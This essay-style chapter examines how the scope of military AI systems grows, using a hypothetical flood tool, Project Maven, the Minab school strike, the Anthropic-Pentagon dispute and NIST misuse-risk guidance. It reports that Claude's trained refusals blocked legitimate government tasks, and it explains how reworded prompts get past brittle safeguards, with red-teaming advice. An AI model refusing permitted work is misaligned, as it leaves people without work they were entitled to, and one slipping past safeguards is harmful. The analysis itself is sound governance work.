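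The functions line has to say what is forbidden as well as what is allowed, because a model can usually do more than its buyer asked for. Nobody can list everything a chatbot can do, so its entry should name the permitted tasks and forbid the ones that worry the ministry most. Connections to other systems need the same care, because linking the flood tool to the population register could let it identify someone on a roof by their face and find their address, without any change to the tool itself.

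A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If the running model's fingerprint differs from the approved model's, the auditors know that somebody replaced or altered the model, but not whether the change did any harm.

A precisely defined scope can delay urgent work. Rivers cross district boundaries, and an engineer should not have to wait for a minister's signature while the next village floods. The statement could let the duty officer extend the area for 72 hours and record why. It could also leave out details that hardly matter, such as which laptop the coordinator uses, because staff will stop reading the statement if they need an amendment every week.

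The ministry should also keep every old version of the written scope, with the name of whoever approved each change. The flood tool came to be used at the border through several small steps, each of which looks minor compared with the one before. A reviewer who compares today's use only with the latest version may find nothing wrong, while the first version would show that the tool's original scope did not include individuals.

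### What the Pentagon approved in 2017

Nobody has published a statement like this for Project Maven, so an outsider has to piece one together. Bob Work, then the deputy defense secretary, created the project on April 26, 2017, because analysts could not keep up with the video US drones were recording. In the founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), Work told a new team to automate part of the analysis for the campaign against ISIS. The team's software would detect and classify objects in drone video and alert an analyst. The team began with six people, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

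The memo and officials' remarks from that year cover several items of a scope statement quite well. The data were video from tactical and medium-altitude drones. Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the project, said it would start with 38 classes of object, and hoped that an analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. Cukor said in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* that AI would "not be selecting a target" in combat "any time soon". The under secretary for intelligence and a steering group that included the department's lawyers oversaw the team, and Work asked for monthly updates.

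The memo contains no list of users, no legal basis and no expiry date. It also allowed the scope to expand, since Work wanted the team to apply similar technology to "other defense intelligence mission areas" once the drone work succeeded. That would include analysing satellite images but, at least on an ordinary reading, not ordering a strike or planning a budget. The Pentagon's budget document for fiscal 2020, *Algorithmic Warfare Cross Functional Team (AWCFT)*, still described Maven as a way to automate the analysis of drone video, at a cost of $221 million that year.

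### From labelling video to arranging strikes

Project Maven includes both image-recognition software and the Maven Smart System, the platform that commanders use. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes the two and gives the fullest short history of both. Some of Maven's growth therefore came from adding a new product, and some from using the original image-recognition software in new ways.

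Google, an early partner in Project Maven, left in 2018 after its staff protested, and Palantir took over soon afterwards. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven in August 2020. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the test did not go especially well, but by 2022 the corps had made Maven a central part of its targeting.

In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, an operator selects an object that the software has marked as a possible target and sees which forces are nearby. The operator compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result, all within the platform. In 2024 the US command for the Middle East fed Maven data from 179 sources, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly.

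Admiral Brad Cooper wrote in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The stated degree of autonomy has therefore barely changed since Cukor's remark in 2017, but software now does much of the work that leads up to the decision.

Language models came next. They let analysts question the system in plain English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and ask for possible courses of action. In November 2024 Palantir and Anthropic announced that they would bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks. The Pentagon expanded its own work with Anthropic in July 2025, but the two later fell out over the company's restrictions on military use.

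Palantir's documents also describe Maven Logic, a tool for building and releasing new functions without writing code. This makes the functions line much harder to keep up to date, because one officer may be able to add a function in an afternoon, without a contract or a supplier's update. Harper reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, presented this sort of freedom as a strength in September 2026, saying that operational users take the process and "reconstruct it" to improve things.

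The number of users also grew, from about 20,000 in May 2025 to more than 100,000 in September 2026. By then the platform had expanded well beyond targeting. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) lists logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budget data among its newer uses, and *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports Stanley's estimate that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. A larger Marine Corps licence took effect on October 1 (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*), and the service has opened Maven to all its commands and organisations (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

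### Who approved the growth

Most of these changes had someone's approval. The table below has gaps where the public record does, and classified documents may well fill some of them.

| Date | Change | Publicly known approval | Not publicly clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Work starts on drone video | Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work | Users, legal basis and expiry date |
| 2018 | Palantir replaces Google as the main partner | The Pentagon, as the customer | What data the new supplier could see |
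| 2020–2022 | An Army corps builds its targeting around the platform | The corps itself | Who approved the move from labelling images to arranging strikes |
| 2022 | The chief AI office and the mapping agency divide Maven between them | The Biden administration | Which of them answered for the whole system |
| 2024 | Licences for several commands, then for all the services | Pentagon and Army contracting offices | Which users received which functions |
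| 2024–2025 | Language models arrive | The Pentagon, through its contracts | What tests the models passed before targeting staff used them |
| March 2026 | Maven becomes a permanent programme | Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg | Whether the order came with a list of permitted uses |
| September 2026 | Officials describe uses in logistics, readiness and budgeting | The chief AI officer supports them publicly | Who approved each use, and when |
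| October 2026 | All Marine Corps commands gain access | The Marine Corps | Whether every account can reach the strike functions |

Much of this record consists of contracts, which show that someone approved a purchase but not that anyone approved a particular use. Accounts of the purchase can also differ. AFCEA's *Army Contracts Artificial Intelligence Targeting System* lists the May 2024 contract as a $480 million Army deal for a prototype, which attracted one bid and runs until 2029. Chowdhry (2024), in *Palantir Wins $480 Million Army Contract For Maven AI Technology*, relays Palantir's account that the chief AI office awarded a production contract, starting with $153 million for certain commands and the Joint Staff. That September, a further $99.8 million extended access to every military service, according to GovCon Wire's *Palantir Receives $100M Army Contract for Maven Smart System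 Expansion* (2024). A licence for every service does not establish which personnel may see target lists.

Responsibility was also divided. From 2022 the chief AI office paid for the licences and managed the text-processing functions, while the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and imagery for the military, handled the image-recognition models. The handover was slow, and an official blamed Congress for the delay (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*).

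Feinberg's memo of March 9, 2026 is the clearest approval of the platform as a whole. It made Maven a "program of record", a formal programme with its own place in the budget, and put the chief AI office in charge within 30 days. Feinberg wanted stable funding for Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). With a single office in charge, a reviewer now knows whom to ask, although that office is also supposed to spread AI through the department. The Pentagon renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to Newsroom America.

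An army can buy a tool for one job, find that it is good at others and use it for those too. This is not misuse if each job is lawful and the right people have examined and approved it. Maven's public history contains no clear sign that anyone expanded it without permission, but a reviewer could not confirm from that history that every use had permission.

### The war with Iran and the school in Minab

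The war that began on February 28, 2026 strained the platform far more than any exercise had. In the first 24 hours, US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven.

On the same day, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation. Other reports give somewhat different totals.

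The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays the most detailed account of what went wrong, from the Los Angeles Times. The United States had once classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site, but the analyst's tool had no link to the official target database, and commanders never saw the note. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the database, and the New York Times found that the imagery was seven years old. Commanders can choose to order an extra check of the intelligence behind a target, but it is not clear whether anyone did.

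Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg they blamed the strike on flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Some headlines went further. Erfan's says the Pentagon blamed AI, and a French account, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, attributes the strike to Palantir's AI, although its summary lists Maven as one of several contributing factors. Reports also disagree about the language model's role. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive part in choosing targets.

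Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That may be right in a narrow sense, because if the database listed a naval facility, software that showed commanders a naval facility was working as designed. But commanders may still have trusted the display too much, or the pace of the strikes may have left no one time to recheck the target.

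The Pentagon's investigation might answer those questions. It began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to CNN reporting relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the results in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not released them by November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). For now, the public case that AI contributed rests largely on the accounts of unnamed officials.

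Nothing published so far suggests that the strike involved scope expansion. Finding military targets was part of Maven's approved work by then. Still, a good scope statement might have exposed the weakness earlier. The data line could have set a maximum age for images, the connections line would have shown which intelligence databases were missing, and the autonomy line could have made the optional check compulsory. Commanders might not have kept to such limits on the first day of a war.

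The staffing cuts could weaken human checks on targets, and no software log would record the change. Suppose ten people check targets and the department dismisses five. The model is the same and a human still approves each strike, but the remaining five have half as long to question each target, so they probably rely more on what the screen shows them. The autonomy line should therefore state how many people check targets and how long they have for each one.

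### When expansion becomes function creep

Scholars call the gradual growth of a system beyond its original purpose "function creep". Hundreds of publications a year used the term, mostly as a complaint, before Koops analysed it in *The concept of function creep* (2021). Koops defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative", and therefore disputable, change in what a data-processing system properly does.

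In other words, the system has become a different kind of thing and people have not properly acknowledged it, so they never had the debate they should have had. Koops uses this lack of acknowledgement to distinguish function creep from innovation. A series of changes can look continuous even when one of them broke with the past.

Maven has certainly become a different kind of system. Software that mislabels a lorry in a drone video may waste a few minutes of an analyst's time, but the same mistake can kill the driver if the label feeds a plan of attack. It is harder to argue that nobody noticed the change, because officials announced the contracts, praised Maven at conferences and told reporters which systems it was replacing.

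Function creep most likely occurred between 2020 and 2022, when an Army corps turned a platform for analysts into the centre of its targeting. The public record does not identify an official who decided that Maven should help arrange strikes as well as find objects. Somebody may have properly approved the change in a classified meeting. In that case there was no function creep inside the Pentagon, but the public still had little chance to discuss the change beforehand.

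The move into logistics looks more like ordinary reuse. Software that counts lorries for an intelligence analyst can count them for a supply officer, and a wrong count may be no more harmful than before. Even so, somebody should check that the data suit the new job. Prins (2011), in *Function creep*, identifies loss of data quality as a neglected risk of such reuse. For example, the flood tool's label "adult on roof" is good enough for sending a boat but a poor basis for deciding which adult to arrest.

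Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, objects that people should expect function creep because designers build these systems to be repurposed. De Vries (2011), in *Hoe waarschijnlijk is function creep?*, comes to a similar view from the study of government, where officials routinely use policy instruments for purposes nobody intended. They are probably right that a scope statement will not stop systems from growing, but it can make the growth visible, and it obliges somebody to defend each change.

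Kornweitz also asks who gets to write the baseline. The people in charge decide what counts as proper use, and security agencies can often set aside limits on data by citing national security. One example is a partnership between the UN's World Food Programme and Palantir to improve the logistics of food aid. The programme said that Palantir had no access to aid recipients' personal data, but Red Crescent workers in Syria still feared that the Assad government would suspect them of passing data to US agencies and retaliate. The possibility of a new use put people in danger even though nobody had changed what the software did.

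Similarly, villagers who hear that the border unit has accounts on the flood tool might hide from a drone sent to rescue them. The ministry probably hasn't consulted them about the scope statement, which is a good reason to publish as much of it as security allows.

Expansion therefore needs a new decision when it changes the harm a mistake would cause or who would suffer from it. Going ahead is wrong if nobody with the authority to decide has considered that change, however many smaller approvals are on file. An unlawful or cruel use remains wrong even if a minister approves it. Giving the flood tool to a second battalion of engineers for the same work in the same districts raises neither problem and needs little more than an updated list of accounts.

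### The military's case for one shared platform

Officers have good reasons to want everything in one place, because the old arrangement worked badly. Cukor said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Stanley described people moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Some drones recorded around the clock without anybody watching the footage.

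In exercises, about 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison somewhat overstates the software's benefit, because the earlier cell was fighting a war. Even if the corps needed ten times as many people in a war, 200 could do the work of 2,000.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that other military work could benefit as much. Artillery units that find targets faster also run out of ammunition faster, so resupply has to speed up too. Planning a day's air missions takes 72 hours, and the enemy may move during that time. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that the main obstacle was access to data, because individual units keep much of it in their own slides and spreadsheets. According to Edwards, the war with Iran also showed that the Pentagon needed better information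 about its stock of munitions.

Minab also supports the argument. The analyst's warning never reached commanders because two systems were not connected. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that linking more systems, and automatically checking targets against public services such as Google Maps, could catch similar errors.

Separate systems did, however, provide some checks by accident. A border analyst who wanted flood pictures once had to ring an engineer, who could ask what they were for. On a shared platform, the analyst may only have to open another tab. Connecting systems removes many of these small checks, and designers have to deliberately restore the important ones.

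They can do so without giving up the platform. A single well-kept set of logs would be easier to audit than eight or nine incompatible ones, provided that the Pentagon approved each use separately and not just the platform as a whole. Strike planning and ammunition planning would then each have a scope statement, with its own users and expiry date, and staff would need a new approval before moving data or functions from one to the other. A supply officer could see how many shells a battery had left but not open its list of possible targets.

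## Limits set by suppliers and the dispute over lawful use

A scope statement records what the customer has decided to allow. The company that supplies the model often has its own rules, set out in a usage policy, and may have several ways to enforce them. These rules can act as an outside check because the customer cannot change them alone. In 2026 Anthropic refused to give up two such rules, and the Pentagon barred the company's Claude models from its systems.

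### What a supplier can see and enforce

The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the lawsuits that followed, gives an unusually detailed account of what a supplier can do once its model is inside a defence network. In it, Judge Rita Lin of the federal trial court in San Francisco described Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security users that the Pentagon had used since March 2025. The table compares Claude Gov with an ordinary commercial service.

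| Means of control | Ordinary commercial service | Claude Gov on the Pentagon's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The supplier can look for breaches and act on them | The customer promises to comply; Anthropic cannot see whether it does |
| Contract terms | Mostly standard | Negotiated; Anthropic could object or sue if it learned of a breach |
| Model training | The model declines some requests | Trained behaviour stays in the model, wherever it runs |
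| Access controls and monitoring | Safeguards spot harmful activity as it happens and sometimes step in | Software scores the risk of each prompt but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores |
| Withdrawal of service | The supplier can close an account | Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a delivered model, but can decline to supply the next one |

Anthropic's usage policy for defence was looser than its public one. In January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic cannot read the department's prompts, so it would learn of a breach only if somebody told it.

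The Pentagon obtained Claude Gov through other companies' platforms, and it was those companies that agreed to Anthropic's policy, so a reviewer may have to read several contracts to establish who promised what to whom. A contract can also require the customer to keep its logs, report new uses and admit a cleared auditor, which would help a reviewer more than another prohibition.

Limits trained into a model still apply where the supplier cannot see how it is used, but they can also block legitimate work. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the commercial model. Anthropic then worked with its partners to fix the problem. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports from the later appeals ruling that restrictions built into Claude had blocked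 tasks for government users more than once. A model also often cannot tell what a request is for. If someone asks it to match 500 names to addresses, it may have no way to tell whether those people need a rescue boat or attended a protest.

Anthropic cannot see the risk scores, but a cleared auditor could ask the department for them and sensibly start by reading prompts from any unit with a cluster of high scores.

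Withdrawing service works best when the customer depends on the supplier's computers, as when Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit in 2025. Anthropic cannot cut off the Pentagon in this way, and it cannot patch Claude like ordinary software. To change Claude, it has to train a complete replacement, which cloud providers and the department test before it is used in operations. Anthropic's leverage therefore comes from its control over the next model, so it has little now but will have a great deal in two years.

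A supplier may also not want to enforce its rules. The supplier of the flood tool helped widen its use, and even a supplier with a strict policy might ignore violations if the border unit's accounts doubled the value of the contract. A reviewer should not take a supplier's silence as evidence that the customer has kept to the rules.

### From contract talks to a security label

The two restrictions caused little trouble at first. While they were in force, the Pentagon granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two.

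On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy with a new AI strategy that required an "any lawful use" clause in all of the department's contracts for AI services. The clause would cover much more than office chatbots. One of the strategy's seven main projects aims to put AI agents into command systems such as Maven, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026).

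The mistrust grew after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive mission abroad, apparently the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote that the executive's question raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use of Claude in the mission.

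On February 24 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger and the second treats it as indispensable. Amodei refused on February 26.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even outside defence. On March 3 Hegseth signed a formal finding that Claude was a supply-chain risk. In a four-page memorandum supporting the finding, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during a war. Yet on March 4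 Michael was still exchanging draft contract language with Amodei, and wrote that "we are very close here".

Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, so on March 9 Anthropic challenged it in both Judge Lin's court and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the label while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges were reluctant to manage how the department obtained vital AI technology "during an active military conflict".

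On August 27, Judge Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The court found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had retreated from the claim that Anthropic had a back door into its deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. The ruling struck down the label under one law and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and it blocked Trump's government-wide ban. It did not oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude, which is the central point of *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

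Four weeks later, on September 25, Anthropic lost the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), in the D.C. Circuit. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the exclusion of Claude from the department's supply chain. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deliberate and deceptive subversion and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced limits on its product. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

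On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the panel had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. Morse based this on the court's reversal of rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion stands unless the full court or the Supreme Court intervenes.

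### How the two courts could disagree

The D.C. Circuit was hearing a separate case, not an appeal from Judge Lin's decision. The law firm Jones Walker explains that the two cases concerned different statutes and that Congress sends challenges under the 2018 law directly to the appeals court.

| Point | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a narrower law on defence purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
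| Measures under review | One label, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | The other label, which excludes Claude from the department's supply chain |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Main technical fact | Anthropic cannot reach a delivered model | Anthropic shapes every new model |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against criticism | The refusal of a contract term caused the exclusion |
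| Notice | Anthropic should have had it beforehand | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |

The wording of the statutes explains much of the difference. Section 3252 concerns an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system, and Judge Lin did not think a company arguing openly over a contract fitted that description. The 2018 law covers any person who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority saw no need for a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On the majority's reading, a supplier can manipulate its own model by training it to refuse a task. The usual security sense of the word is much narrower.

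Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's own words pointed to other threats. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition.

The judges also considered different versions of the model. Judge Lin looked at the copy already on the Pentagon's systems, which Anthropic cannot access or change. The majority considered the next version, because the department cannot rely for ever on models "trapped in amber". Both descriptions are accurate, but a reviewer should keep them separate, because a supplier that cannot interfere with a current operation may still have a large say in what the system does after an update.

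The free-speech findings are harder to reconcile. They differ partly because the courts reviewed different measures. Judge Lin reviewed a boycott that extended to business unrelated to defence, which is difficult to explain as a security precaution, while the appeals court reviewed a narrower exclusion. But the same officials took all these steps within a week, and they are unlikely to have had a different motive under each statute.

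### Who should set the limits?

The government argues that if five suppliers each have a list of forbidden uses, an officer planning an operation has to know all five lists and guess how each company would interpret its own. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception. In the government's view, a commander could not safely plan an operation that depended on such a call, even if Anthropic always agreed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause important operations to fail.

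There is also a democratic argument against letting suppliers set limits. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can dismiss the head of a private company. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argued that a supplier cannot embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". A company that uses such a veto wisely today may also have different owners in five years, who may use it less wisely.

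There is little evidence that Anthropic itself created this uncertainty. The department knew about both limits in advance, and the company could not stop a model in use. Refusals trained into a model are a better reason to worry, but the department tests each new model and can reject one that refuses too much. Judge Lin noted that the government's record contained no explanation of why such tests would be insufficient.

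Amodei accepted that the department, not Anthropic, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. Part of the company's case was that the law has not kept up with AI. An agency might lawfully hold millions of scattered records of where people travel, shop and worship, and learn little from them because nobody has time to read them all. A model could use the same records to profile every person in them. If the legislature never considered that possibility, this profiling may be lawful only because nobody has yet decided whether to allow it.

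The other part concerned the product's reliability. Anthropic thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people, and said it based its limits on its knowledge of how its models fail. A helicopter maker can similarly set a maximum load without trying to command the air force, although an air force can test the load itself and decide to exceed it in an emergency.

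Anthropic's limits also had weaknesses. The phrase "mass surveillance of Americans" does not specify how many people must be watched for surveillance to count as "mass", and it excludes people who are not American. The judgment about reliability could become outdated as models improve, so a supplier that relies on such a judgment should publish test results and a date for reviewing it.

The government is probably right that elected authorities should have the last word, but that is a reason for those authorities to write limits themselves. Congress could pass a law on AI surveillance. The Pentagon could put both restrictions into its own scope statements, with exceptions that a duty officer can grant and must record. The officer planning at night would then have one list to follow. Even if the supplier lost the right to enforce a limit, its warning that the model is unfit for a task would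 still be evidence, and a reviewer should ask what the department did about it.

### The terms for OpenAI and Google

Hegseth's strategy applied to every supplier, so OpenAI's and Google's contracts presumably contain the lawful-use clause if the department signed or renewed them after January 9. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns.

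OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. Amodei was not a neutral judge, since he led a competitor that had just lost the Pentagon as a customer. A safety layer could be stronger than Anthropic's contractual limits if it blocks forbidden requests on a network that the supplier cannot see, but it could be weaker if it only records them or if the customer can switch it off.

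Google's deployment was earlier and less sensitive. Its Gemini model was the first on GenAI.mil, where Federal News Network reported that staff could use it for sensitive but unclassified data. Permission to handle such data does not establish which uses Google accepted, and terms that suit office work may be poorly suited to targeting. Views within the companies also differed, and employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

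To compare the three suppliers properly, a reviewer would need the signed contracts and every amendment. The reviewer would also have to find out who can change the safeguards, who sees the logs and whether the terms still apply when a contractor such as Palantir resells the model.

### What "any lawful use" tells a reviewer

Under the lawful-use clause, the supplier agrees not to forbid uses that the law allows. The clause still limits use, because an unlawful use would breach the contract. But it does not specify users, data, functions or places, and it has no expiry date of its own. To prove a breach, an auditor would have to show that a use was illegal, which can take lawyers years and may depend on secret facts.

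A new statute, presidential order or legal opinion may also allow a use that was previously barred, without any change to the contract. If the department's own lawyers decide what is lawful, the organisation under review is interpreting its only limit, perhaps in a document the supplier will never see.

The clause does not show that a lawyer examined each use, that the model is good at the task or that it will follow every instruction, since it may still be trained to refuse some. Nor is the clause evidence of abuse. The Pentagon's insistence on access for every lawful purpose does not prove that it planned mass surveillance, and a reviewer cannot conclude from Anthropic's refusal that its other customers behaved well.

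Suppose the flood tool's contract allowed any lawful use, and a border statute permitted the analyst to search for the man. The search would comply with the contract but fall outside the scope statement, which covers engineers looking for people in danger. The auditors should report it as unauthorised scope expansion. They should also ask for the legal opinion behind the search and check whether it is dated before or after the search.

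## Assessing which harmful uses a system makes possible

A misuse assessment estimates who could do harm with a system, and how much more harm they could do with it than without it. This can help a ministry work out what else people could do with the flood tool before buying it. Software that finds stranded families from the air may be just as good at finding journalists or deserters. A legal opinion can settle whether the law permitted the border analyst's search, but it is less help in predicting other uses.

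The most detailed official guidance is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is voluntary, and NIST wrote it mainly for companies that develop large general-purpose models. It is also still a draft. NIST released this second version in January 2025 and took comments until March 15. In December 2025, Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* still listed those comments as being processed, and NIST does not seem to have published anything newer. The executive order behind the draft excluded AI in national security systems from this work, and President Trump has since revoked the order. A reviewer of a military system can still use the guidance's method.

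### Five steps, tried on the flood tool

Cut down to what a defence reviewer needs, the method looks like this:

1. List what the system can do, including things nobody ordered.
2. Name the people who might misuse it, and what they would want.
3. Compare what those people could do without it.
4. Judge how bad the harm would be.
5. Subtract the effect of the safeguards, as far as tests support it.

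NIST suggests assessing what a system can do by looking at how people have used and misused similar models, then testing the new one as hard as an attacker would, with better prompts, extra software or further training. The supplier's brochure is a poor guide, and a short test can be too. A tester who tries the flood tool for an afternoon might report that it loses track of people under trees, even though an analyst with a month to practise might find a setting that fixes this.

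For each possible misuse, NIST recommends writing a "threat profile", which covers the person or group, the sequence of tasks they must complete, where the model helps and the harm that follows. Listing the tasks matters because the tool may help with only one of them. To arrest a critic, the border unit needs a picture, a name, an address and a patrol. The flood tool supplies only the picture, so restricting access to the population register might prevent more arrests than any change to the tool.

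NIST mostly has malicious outsiders in mind, but it also recognises that people can misuse access they hold legitimately. In an army that may be the likelier problem. Three profiles for the flood tool might look like this:

| Who | What the tool adds | What they could do without it | Harm if they succeed | Safeguard to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A border analyst looking for a government critic | Follows one person through thousands of images | Ask informers, or watch the video by eye | Wrongful arrest, perhaps worse | A block on following individuals |
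| An engineer who sells pictures to burglars | Finds empty houses quickly | Drive around the flooded streets | Stolen property | Logs of every image opened, and somebody who reads them |
| A foreign intelligence service with a stolen password | Shows where the army is working | Buy satellite images | An attack on the engineers' camp | Passwords that expire quickly |

The third column keeps the assessment fair by accounting for what people can already do with other tools. NIST's guidance deals only with marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond that. The ministry should therefore worry more about the analyst than about the engineer, because the analyst could never watch thousands of hours of video by eye, while a burglar with a car does not need the flood tool.

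Severity is harder to put on one scale. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) cites Chauncey Starr, who helped to found the study of nuclear risk and noticed that people can count the same harm in different ways. If the border unit locks up one man for a year, or 365 villagers for a day each, the total is 365 days either way, but someone who cares most about what happens to each individual will think the year in prison is much worse. A reviewer should therefore report how many people a misuse could hurt and how badly, rather than multiply the two into a single score.

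Starr also thought that in a democracy technical experts should only estimate the risk, and elected officials should decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have taken over that decision and justify lower safety standards by pointing to an arms race with China. Starr's division of labour suits the flood tool, because the auditors can estimate how often the border unit might track the wrong person but should not decide how many such mistakes the country accepts.

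Reviewers assess safeguards last because it is easy to overestimate them. NIST warns that safeguards are often brittle, and that a model trained to refuse a harmful request will often comply if someone rewords it. If a filter has a 90% chance of blocking each harmful request, independently of the others, an attacker who makes ten attempts has about a 65% chance of getting at least one through.

The usual test uses a red team, a group that plays the attacker. NIST recommends choosing people who are independent of the developer and have no reason to want the test to fail. They should know at least as much about the system as a real attacker would, and if they have less time or skill, the organisers should make their task easier to compensate. It also helps to run the test both with the safeguards on and with them off. If the red team succeeds equally often in both cases, the test gives no evidence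 that the safeguards reduce misuse.

### The arithmetic of added risk

Suppose people make 100 attempts a year at some harmful act, such as breaking into a hospital's computers. If 2% of attempts succeed without a hypothetical AI tool and 5% succeed with it, the tool adds 3 successes a year, which is the number of attempts multiplied by the difference between the two success rates.

If the supplier restricts access so that only 20 of the 100 attempts can use the tool, the tool adds 20 × 3%, or 0.6 successes a year. The other 80 attempts still happen and succeed 2% of the time, so the yearly total falls from 5 to 2.6.

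The weak point is the 5%, because nobody can observe it before the tool is in use.

| Assumed success rate with the tool | Successes added if everyone has it | Successes added if 20 attempts have it |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 3 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 8 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 18 | 3.6 |

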